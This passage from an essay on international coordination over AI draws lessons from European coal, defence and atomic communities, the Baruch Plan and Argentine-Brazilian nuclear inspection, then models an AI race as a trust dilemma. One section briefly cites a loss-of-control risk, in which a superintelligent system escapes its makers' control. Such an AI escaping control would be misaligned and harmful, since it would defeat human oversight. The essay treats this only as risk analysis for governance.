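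The treaty also banned producing weapons, or doing technical research on them, without a licence from the Commissariat, the new Community's nine-member executive. The ban covered everything from military rifles to atomic weapons, and illegal production could bring a fine of fifty times the value of the goods. Arms companies would have stayed separate and kept the same owners. This licensing rule is probably the closest precedent in the three treaties for a law requiring AI developers to obtain a licence before training a powerful model.

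When the French National Assembly began considering the treaty in August 1954, four of the six states had ratified it and Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August the deputies voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended debate on the treaty. Time's *France* reported a former prime minister's protest that they had rejected it without hearing either René Pleven, who had proposed the army, or Schuman, who had signed the treaty. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Final Vote*, the veteran politician Édouard Herriot, speaking for the opponents, had told the deputies that the Community "would mean the end of France".

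Mourlon-Druol, a historian at the European University Institute, gives three reasons for the treaty's defeat. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended in 1953, so German rearmament seemed less urgent. The French elections of 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed a European army. German negotiators had removed the parts of the original plan that treated their country as inferior, which made the treaty fairer but less acceptable in France. Deschamps (1997), in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, adds that many people still remembered the Nazi occupation, that Britain would have stayed outside, and that American pressure irritated French deputies.

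France also had more to lose from a shared army than West Germany did. West Germany had no army in 1952, so it could only gain. France would have given up most of its existing army while fighting a war in Indochina. It had less to lose over coal, since French companies kept their mines and gained access to German coal.

West Germany began to rearm anyway in May 1955, as a member of NATO, the American-led alliance, and with much more independence than the rejected treaty would have allowed. France and Germany then stayed at peace with separate armies. This would have surprised anyone who had supported the merger as the only safe way to rearm Germany, but it fits what Deutsch found about separate states.

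### Why Euratom never merged nuclear programmes

After the defeat, governments looked for other sectors to integrate. Monnet preferred atomic energy to a general common market because he thought cooperation in one technical field was more likely to succeed. In March 1957 the six signed two treaties in Rome. One created the European Economic Community, which would build the common market, and the other created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom.

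The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Community, known as Euratom, ownership of special fissile materials, including plutonium and enriched uranium. But the next article gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and the Community's option to buy. A government could therefore learn very little from Euratom's ownership about who would decide what to do with its reactors. The same could be true of public ownership of AI companies if the public's shares carried no voting rights.

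Euratom's safeguards were more substantial. It had to supervise nuclear materials to ensure that users did not divert them from their declared purposes, but those purposes could be military. When the French parliament passed a law in December 1960 to finance a nuclear strike force, Euratom had no power to stop it.

The Euratom treaty did not provide for pooling or coordinating nuclear research, so countries duplicated each other's work. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* says the members could not agree on a single type of reactor or separate civil from military uses, and that France wanted to run its own programmes. Each government also expected benefits in proportion to what it paid in. CVCE (1997) attributes the division of Euratom's Joint Research Centre among Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany to this demand for a "fair return".

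By 1965 Euratom was in crisis. In 1966 Eduardo Battaglia, a vice-president of the European Parliament, told his colleagues that it could not rise above its members' national ambitions. According to the abstract of *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, it stagnated from 1967 to 1969, then abandoned its plan for a common industry and turned to research such as nuclear fusion. Although its members could not agree on a common programme, they kept a common system of inspection, which is still in the treaty. Governments that refuse to build AI together might likewise accept inspections if they didn't have to give up what they most want to build.

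### Four explanations of what comes first

Deutsch expected compatible values, contact and mutual responsiveness to come before a successful merger. Ernst Haas reversed much of that order, treating trust and a sense of community as results of a common institution. His theory, neofunctionalism, holds that governments can begin by giving such an institution real power over one sector. Companies and unions that benefit will start to take their demands to it and shift some of their loyalty to it. Other industries will see the benefits and ask for the same. Problems in one sector will also turn out to depend on policy in another, as when a common coal market raises questions about railway rates. Integration in one sector thus creates pressure to integrate others, a process called spillover.

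The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik gives institutions a smaller role in his theory, liberal intergovernmentalism. He argues that governments first decide what they want, based mainly on the economic interests of powerful groups at home. They then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Governments give authority to a common body to make their promises credible, because a court or an independent regulator makes it harder for a later government to break them. In his account, governments don't need to trust one another beforehand, and they may never develop a shared loyalty.

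Federalists such as the Italian Altiero Spinelli wanted a constitution first. They expected national governments to keep control of any partial community, so they thought Europe needed an elected common government before its people could develop common politics. They came closest to this goal through the Defence Community, whose treaty required the Assembly to plan an elected body that could form part of a federation. In March 1953 parliamentarians in Strasbourg finished a draft statute for a political community that would have included coal, steel and defence.

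These explanations disagree about cause and effect, and the three communities can test them, at least roughly.

Haas best explains how the Coal and Steel Community began, since an institution with real powers did come before trust. His predictions about what would follow were less accurate. Alter and Steinberg find no general shift of loyalty to the Community even in the 1980s, when it was most active, and companies still wanted help from whoever would give it. In 1954 France rejected the next large step, and when the six members created the Economic Community, they gave its executive weaker enforcement powers than the High Authority had.

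There was some spillover of a different kind, in that negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as a model for the common market. They copied its procedure for national courts to refer questions to the European Court, and that procedure later proved very important. The common market also grew into something much larger than a coal regulator. But governments chose to copy what had been useful and leave out what they disliked, so the process was less automatic than the one Haas had described.

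Haas came to share some of these doubts. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Economic Community's meetings for about six months in a dispute over money and majority voting. In the preface to the 1968 edition of his book, Haas conceded that he had underestimated what a nationalist leader could do. In 1975 he published the monograph *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*.

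Moravcsik's theory fits the later history of coal and steel well. Governments refused to use the High Authority when their interests differed in 1959 and turned to its successor when their interests converged in 1981. The theory also fits Euratom, where each member wanted its own money back. It explains less convincingly why governments chose such strong institutions. In *Showing Ideas as Causes*, Parsons (2002) points out that France was the only major state to insist on the "community" model for the Economic Community, and attributes this to leaders who believed in it. Economic interests also cannot explain why France proposed a European army and then rejected it, or why the debate was so bitter.

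The federalist plan for a constitution failed when the plan for a European army did, because the two were linked. No parliament voted on the constitution separately, so the vote against the army is only indirect evidence against it. The stall of the 1960s supports part of the federalist argument, because national governments kept control, as Spinelli had feared, but it doesn't show how anyone could have persuaded them to give it up.

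Deutsch's argument fits the army best. The Defence Community required many of the conditions on his longer list for a merger, including loyalty to common institutions, only nine years after the German occupation of France. Coal and steel is harder for him to explain. He could answer that the six had merged only one kind of regulation, which needs fewer conditions than merging countries, and that the founders of the Council of Europe had already established regular contact in 1949. Both points are fair, but they mean that a limited binding institution can come very early.

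### The American guarantee

This all happened under American protection, so France could accept a stronger German economy without relying on German goodwill. Hansen (2026) argues in *EU Integration After the Liberal International Order* that the American security umbrella allowed Europe to integrate its economies deeply while leaving defence aside. He criticises the main theories of integration for neglecting this, and notes that Moravcsik gives geopolitics only a secondary role.

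The guarantee made it safer to share coal, but it made a merged army less necessary, because NATO offered another way to rearm Germany. Even the proposed European army would have served under NATO's supreme commander in wartime.

Protection may matter less once institutions exist. Hansen observes that the European Union has issued joint debt and coordinated arms deliveries to Ukraine while the American-led order has been weakening. But defence remains difficult. Decode39's *FCAS and the limits of European strategic integration* reports that a Franco-German programme to build a fighter aircraft failed, more than seventy years after the two countries first tried to share an army. The states that issued the joint debt also had decades of shared law, which the six did not have in 1950.

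### Does AI resemble coal or an army?

None of these sources makes the comparison with AI, so what follows is inference. AI looks most like coal when companies in one country compete to sell it. A regulator could inspect their data centres, collect information and set limits while each company kept its owners and staff. American companies already answer to common institutions of the kind the six states had to create. The European Commission, which took over the High Authority's powers in 1967, now regulates AI companies in Europe in a similar way through its AI Office.

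But AI would be harder to inspect than coal or steel. Steelworks sold their product by the tonne at published prices that inspectors could check, and companies still evaded the High Authority's rules. Inspectors can count an AI company's chips, but they cannot tell from its sales records whether a model has dangerous abilities. An AI regulator would therefore need better verification than the High Authority had, and would need it from the beginning.

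AI looks more like an army than like coal in relations between the American and Chinese governments. Each sees it as a source of national power, and a merger would require each to reveal or give up an advantage. Trump's reasons for refusing a joint venture with China resemble those of the French deputies who rejected the European Defence Community in 1954. West Germany could accept joint control of its coal partly because the alternative was foreign control or continued suspicion, but the leading AI power has no such reason to merge.

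Atomic energy may be the closest match to AI, because in both fields the same research serves civil and military purposes. In Euratom, governments shared inspections and some laboratories but kept the valuable work in their national programmes. Proposals for an international AI laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, face the same risk, because each member might treat the laboratory as an addition to its national programme rather than a replacement.

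The European cases therefore support early binding rules more than early merged development. The one early success covered a limited sector, offered every member something it wanted and gave each a court where it could bring complaints. It also had an outside protector, the United States, which did not compete for control of the Community. The United States could not protect an AI agreement with its allies in the same way, because it would be the most powerful developer in the group. An agreement between the United States and China would have no outside protector.

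## The Baruch Plan and the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency

In 1946, no outside power could have protected an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as the Americans protected Western Europe. The United States still proposed a merger, offering to hand its atomic bombs and factories to an international authority if every other country gave that authority control of its uranium and its dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet government refused and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Argentina and Brazil were also rivals, but they began with a modest nuclear accord in 1980, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, and never merged their programmes. The comparison is uneven because Argentina and Brazil had much less to lose.

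### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American government needed a proposal for the commission, so a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

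The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that a ban on bombs enforced only by inspectors offered no prospect of security. Making reactor fuel involves many of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the real purpose of a lawful plant. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. Inspectors could also fall behind the science, and they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

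The consultants therefore proposed merging the dangerous parts of every national programme into an Atomic Development Authority, which would also regulate the rest. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that produced material for bombs, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and private bodies could do the remaining work under licence, including most research and, in time, some power generation.

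This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out its purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants among countries so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. A seizure would have warned the other countries and left them time to respond.

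The consultants wanted to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is impossible. Some of the work they had classed as safe was therefore dangerous. They did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the Authority to study explosives partly so that it would be the first to notice.

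The Authority would take over in stages, first raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States would release its technical knowledge as each stage required it. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the existing American plants would still be on American soil.

Barnard and colleagues thought the order and timing of these steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They left the schedule to the negotiators, who never agreed on one.

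### Punishment without a veto

The American delegate to the Commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the idea of an Authority that would manage everything dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His most important addition was a proposal that the treaty set penalties for possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's plants or obstructing its work.

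Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations. He argued that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for a long debate.

The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who advised his country's delegation, recalls that only Poland supported the Soviet Union among the other eleven members of the Commission. His paper *A forerunner of the NPT?* describes the clause on the veto as especially distasteful to the Soviet government. A majority friendly to the United States could have used the clause to authorise action against the Soviet Union.

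Some Americans thought Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway and a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, added that the other signatories would then be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. Their argument seems right, because no voting rule could have made it safe to punish a country with an army like the Soviet Union's.

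Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a draft treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy any bombs they had within three months of the treaty taking effect and pass laws to punish violations within six. Two committees under the Security Council would deal with scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, Goldschmidt considered the proposal equivalent to American disarmament with nothing in return and no international inspection to confirm that others were complying.

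### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs and under some form of control. They disagreed about which should come first.

| | American plan | Soviet proposals of 1946 and 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country and takes control of them | A treaty banning atomic bombs takes effect |
| **Middle** | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States shares its knowledge in stages | The United States destroys its bombs |
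| **End** | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has | A separate treaty sends inspectors to mines and plants |

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet government relied on keeping the locations of its factories and military sites secret to protect against atomic attack. Once the Americans had the survey, they could also have abandoned the plan, having given up very little. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

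The Soviet sequence put the Americans at a similar risk. They were sending their soldiers home from Europe and counting on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. They would have had to destroy their bombs before finding out whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December 1946 Gromyko cabled Moscow the American answer that a ban had to be part of a system of control, because a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it (translated in Wilson Center, 1946).

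The Soviet position softened a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned in October 1946 that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By the end of the year Gromyko had also accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, though he would not accept majority voting on punishments.

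Baruch forced a vote on 30 December. Ten countries supported the Commission's report, which included his ban on the veto, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch resigned soon afterwards, and a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI describes his plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

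In June 1947 Gromyko returned with a much fuller proposal, for binding rules without a merger. Mines and nuclear plants would all stay in national hands, but an international commission would inspect them regularly and investigate further if it suspected a violation. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues the next day that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. However, the Soviet government still insisted that the ban on bombs take effect before countries concluded the treaty on inspection. The Western majority rejected the proposal by nine votes to two in April 1948. A month later, after more than 200 meetings, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

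The American plan did include stages. The resolution that created the Commission called for separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next, and Baruch quoted it in his speech. But every country had to accept the eventual merger at the outset, and the first stage was large and irreversible, since the Soviet Union could not undo a survey of its uranium. In staged coordination, by contrast, the parties start with steps they can accept even if nothing follows.

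### Why the plan failed

Stalin had probably made a merger impossible before Baruch spoke. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up in the last week of 1946, days before the Commission voted. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up the American one. Such a late recollection deserves some caution, but it fits the Soviet government's actions at the time. If Gromyko was right, a concession on the veto would not have saved the plan.

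The American monopoly also made compromise less attractive in Washington, where many officials expected it to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and the technology to use poorer ore. Others expected the bomb to give the United States more influence in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's schedule as containing a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages and lost little. They conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

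Goldschmidt puts more weight on distrust. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies had made relations worse. Inspections were also an obstacle, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them what to bomb while only they had atomic bombs. Greater trust would have made that risk easier for the Soviets to accept, but it would still have been serious.

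The terms themselves are the hardest cause to assess. Goldschmidt had helped write the Western rejection of the 1947 proposal, and later wondered whether he had helped destroy a unique chance. He and his colleagues were so convinced that an international body had to own the dangerous plants that they would not consider inspection as a basis for talks. He doubted that either side would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but thought continued negotiation might have led to a treaty that left only two countries with bombs, in limited numbers. This is much more modest than the claim that the Baruch Plan could have worked, and more believable. Even so, he suspected that the Soviet leaders had offered inspection only because they were sure the West would refuse it.

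Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would probably not have helped, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as rough military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union. One failure doesn't prove that rivals will never merge their programmes, but it is a poor precedent for asking a country to open its secret programme to a rival that is ahead.

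### Narrower agreements from 1963

The superpowers had more success with narrower agreements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so it did not need inspectors there. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the parties could not agree on inspections.

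The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United Nations had helped establish in 1957. Five nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The inspections resembled those Gromyko had proposed in 1947. Goldschmidt notes with some irony that 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined by early 1986, on terms he and his colleagues had once called completely unrealistic.

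The 1946 consultants were therefore too pessimistic about inspection, at least for countries with no strong desire for a bomb. But they were right that a determined government could exploit the weaknesses of inspection. Iraq belonged to the NPT and still hid a weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Eleven years from accord to inspection

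Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence since the nineteenth century. *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry* (Stuenkel, 2015) calls their rivalry the dominant dynamic in South America until the 1980s. Both had growing nuclear programmes, and both refused to join the NPT, which they considered unfair because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons. In the 1970s they were also quarrelling over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina. Even then, their nuclear experts were beginning to cooperate on a small scale.

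The governments settled the dispute over the dam in October 1979, and the military rulers of both countries signed the nuclear accord seven months later. It covered research, exchanges of specialists and trade in nuclear materials and components, but it did not provide for inspections or require either country to give anything up.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1980 | The two military governments sign an accord on peaceful nuclear cooperation |
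| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil's president that it can enrich uranium, shortly before telling the world |
| November 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil issue a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working group |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Brazil tells Alfonsín that it can enrich uranium, shortly before telling the world |
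| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza |
| November 1990 | Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, announce a common system for tracking nuclear material |
| July 1991 | The two countries renounce nuclear weapons in a binding agreement and create a joint inspection agency |
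| December 1991 | They sign a safeguards agreement with that agency and the IAEA |
| March 1994 | The four-party agreement takes effect |

The early steps required little sacrifice. Argentina's advance notice in 1983 spared Brazil an unpleasant surprise and revealed only what Argentina was about to announce anyway. Brazil gave Argentina similar notice in 1987.

The presidential visits went further, because enrichment can produce material for bombs and Argentina had built Pilcaniyeu in secret. Each president brought nuclear officials who could judge some of what they saw, though a tour could not prove what a plant had produced or rule out another plant elsewhere. Neither country had to take every step first. Sarney saw Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited Aramar nine months later. Between visits, the working group of diplomats and nuclear officials kept meeting, and in 1988 the governments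 made it permanent.

Januário (2019), in a thesis on the role of identity in this cooperation, dates the growth of confidence to 1985–1991. That fairly describes the busiest period, but the two countries took eleven years from the first accord to agree to inspections, and the four-party agreement took almost fourteen to come into force.

### How the two countries inspect each other

The July 1991 agreement, signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, bans the testing, manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons. It also bans nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, because the same device would work as a bomb. To check compliance, the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

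Each country keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them to ABACC. The agency then sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They compare the records with what is there by counting and weighing items, taking samples for analysis, and examining the seals and cameras that guard material between visits. If a plant has less uranium than its records show, its managers have to account for the difference.

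Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and join ABACC for individual missions. This arrangement addresses a worry raised in 1946, that nobody with enough expertise would want to spend a career as an inspector. The inspectors know how nuclear plants operate, and it is in their country's interest that they notice if the neighbour is cheating.

A commission with two members from each country supervises the agency, so neither side can outvote the other. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States, but there is no swift punishment like the one Baruch proposed. Losing the neighbour's restraint may be a sufficient penalty when each country can build what the other builds.

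Two neighbours that inspect only each other could agree to hide something from everyone else. The four-party agreement addresses this risk by letting the IAEA inspect as well. The IAEA and ABACC coordinate their visits to avoid duplicating work, but each reaches its own conclusions.

The two countries' nuclear programmes stayed separate. Argentina continued to build heavy-water reactors, while Brazil's navy worked on enrichment and a nuclear-powered submarine. ABACC enforces binding rules on both programmes, but it runs no reactors or enrichment plants and, unlike Euratom, does not formally own nuclear fuel.

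The countries have also kept some of their technology secret. In 2004 Brazil would not let the IAEA see all of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its designs. The two sides agreed that parts of the machines would stay hidden while inspectors checked the uranium going in and coming out. The episode shows that inspectors can sometimes verify a process without learning how to copy it, though sceptics worried that other countries would demand the same treatment.

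### An easier case than it looks

The usual account is that Argentina and Brazil were rivals that stepped back from a nuclear arms race. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes Sarney and Alfonsín as taking a leap of faith in trusting each other. It lists three crises that could have led to a race: the dispute over Itaipu, Argentina's enrichment announcement, and the 1986 discovery of deep shafts at Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force site that looked suitable for a nuclear test.

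Researchers who questioned former officials at a conference in March 2012 concluded that Argentina and Brazil had a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one, according to the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012). Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that neither country was close to a full weapons programme, and that foreign intelligence agencies had overestimated both.

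Argentina and Brazil also had little military need for a bomb. Some Brazilian officers wanted to keep the option open, but Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that they never prevailed. The navy, which won control of the programme, argued for submarine engines and against weapons. The shafts at Cachimbo suggest that someone in the air force was still interested in weapons. Still, Argentina and Brazil were giving up only an option, while Truman would have had to give up a bomb and Stalin the means of soon getting one.

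Civilian rule explains part of the timing. Alfonsín took office in December 1983 and Sarney in March 1985, and the visits and inspections all came afterwards. Both presidents were trying to establish authority over armed forces that had recently governed their countries, and opening nuclear plants to a neighbour also helped them find out what their own officers were doing. Military governments had already signed the 1980 accord and begun giving advance notice in 1983, so civilian rule seems to have deepened the cooperation rather than started it.

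American pressure gave Argentina and Brazil a common grievance before they had much trust in each other. In the late 1970s the United States tried to stop other countries from selling them sensitive nuclear technology. Both governments considered this a bigger threat than each other's nuclear programmes, according to Americas Quarterly. Outside pressure probably also pushed them towards inspections later, because both were in financial trouble and needed foreign technology and credit. Inspections by ABACC and the IAEA made these easier to obtain without joining the NPT, which they disliked. Argentina joined anyway in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

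This makes the case weaker evidence that small steps can end an arms race, though it may be better evidence that they can prevent one. When Argentina revealed its enrichment plant in 1983, Brazil could have treated the news as proof of a secret bomb project and sped up its own work. Advance notice and, later, the visits made that less likely. Nobody can say whether a race would have followed without them, but the Birmingham finding is as consistent with this interpretation as with the view that there was never any danger.

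The order of events also differs a little from Adler and Barnett's phases, in which monitoring comes early and fades as trust grows. Argentina and Brazil set up formal monitoring only after a decade of contact, when most of the remaining suspicion came from other countries.

### Chips in place of uranium

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history partly for people thinking about AI, and they point out several differences. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI and much of the science is public. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI development. A country also gains little from more bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. One difference may make coordination on AI easier, since they think today's great powers are better informed about each other than those of 1946 and less completely opposed. Signore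 Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which also draws the comparison, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

The remaining comparisons are inferences. The American consultants built their plan around uranium because it was scarce, physical and indispensable. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, although companies have already installed millions of them. The consultants' best idea was that a banned activity is easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. For AI, this would favour a ban on very large training runs outside registered data centres, since inspectors could treat any other large site as a violation. But such a ban would require only a licensing system, not an international body that owns the data centres or develops the models.

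An AI treaty between the United States and China could easily run into the same dispute as in 1946. If the United States is ahead, it may want to inspect Chinese data centres before slowing down, while China may want the Americans to slow down before it reveals where its data centres are and what it can do with them. Drafters can reduce this problem by dividing each concession into smaller parts for the two sides to exchange in turn, but they cannot remove it while one side has a large lead.

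The Argentine and Brazilian steps would be easier to copy. Each government could warn the other before announcing a dangerous new capability, and later invite its officials to visit a testing laboratory. Neither would have to stop development or reveal how its models work. But Argentina and Brazil moved slowly. At their pace, the American-Chinese AI dialogue of September 2026 would lead to mutual inspections in about 2037. Argentina and Brazil could take that long because neither was close to building a bomb.

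## When small steps build trust, and how long that takes

How long AI developers would need, compared with Argentina and Brazil, depends on how confident each must be in the others before it can safely hold back, and on how much each kept promise adds to that confidence. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can give rough estimates of both. The estimates are guesses because nobody has measured the payoffs of an AI race, but calculating them shows which assumptions matter.

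### Why a race might be a trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. In a trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as a trust dilemma. The usual case for an American race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, winning could be as disastrous as losing.

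A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was complete. Secrecy would not remove the danger, because the rival could keep up if the research leaked and would have more reason to attack if it did not. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A leap sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would leave them little time to test their controls. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's institutions.

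A government that accepts all this would rather have nobody build superintelligence than build it alone, so it races only because it thinks its rival might build it.

### How confident each side must be

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to race, with these payoffs for the one making the choice:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

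Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so it does better by holding back only if p is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to hold back should still race, because holding back loses it 2 points if the rival races and gains it only 1 if the rival holds back too.

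Verification can lower the threshold. If inspectors catch a cheating rival early, the government that held back can restart its programme before it falls hopelessly behind. Suppose this raises its payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1.5. Holding back is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 1/3. Holding back is now the better choice even if the government thinks its rival will probably cheat, as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 2/3.

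Katzke and Futerman use more hopeful payoffs, with 10 for each state if both restrain and 1 for each if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to one that races alone, but their argument needs those two figures swapped. With them swapped, restraint is the better choice for a state if the probability that the other also restrains is above 1/9. This fits their claim that verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

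But the threshold is just as sensitive to how bad it would be to be cheated. If a government expected permanent subjugation from restraining itself alone, and valued that outcome at −10, the threshold in the first example would rise from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. A decisive military advantage would make that fear reasonable, so the assumption that makes winning dangerous also makes it dangerous to trust a rival.

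### When the prize is too tempting

A decisive advantage could also bring back the temptation to cheat. In the example, racing alone is worth 3, which could represent a 50% chance of a safe victory worth 6 and a 50% chance of a disaster worth 0. If a government put its chance of a safe victory above two in three, racing alone would be worth more than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, which no number of kept promises would solve.

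The choice of model depends largely on whether leaders believe they could win without a war and keep control of the AI they built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a leader who thinks it unlikely could accept their logic and still race. They also treat each state as a single actor, but the concentration of power that they count as a danger to the country might look like a benefit to the people who would hold it.

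By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, treats AI development as a contest in which each side always does better by defecting. It cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But this is weak evidence about whether rivals at peace can restrain themselves, because the two countries were already at war.

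It is also uncertain how decisive a lead would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the hope of gaining a decisive advantage, or the fear of a rival gaining one, could push even responsible developers to cut corners. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If either view is right, racing alone is less tempting.

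Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the American and Chinese governments are fully racing yet. China does not publicly appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. If they are right, some American officials are underestimating the chance of Chinese restraint, and may provoke a race by insisting that one has begun.

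A legislature can change the payoffs for companies in its country, an option that rival states lack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival. If companies faced a penalty worth 2.5 points for racing, each would get 0.5 for racing alone and −0.5 for racing alongside its rival, so restraint would be the better choice in both cases. The companies would not have to merge or trust each other, but they would have to expect the government to catch and punish them if they raced.

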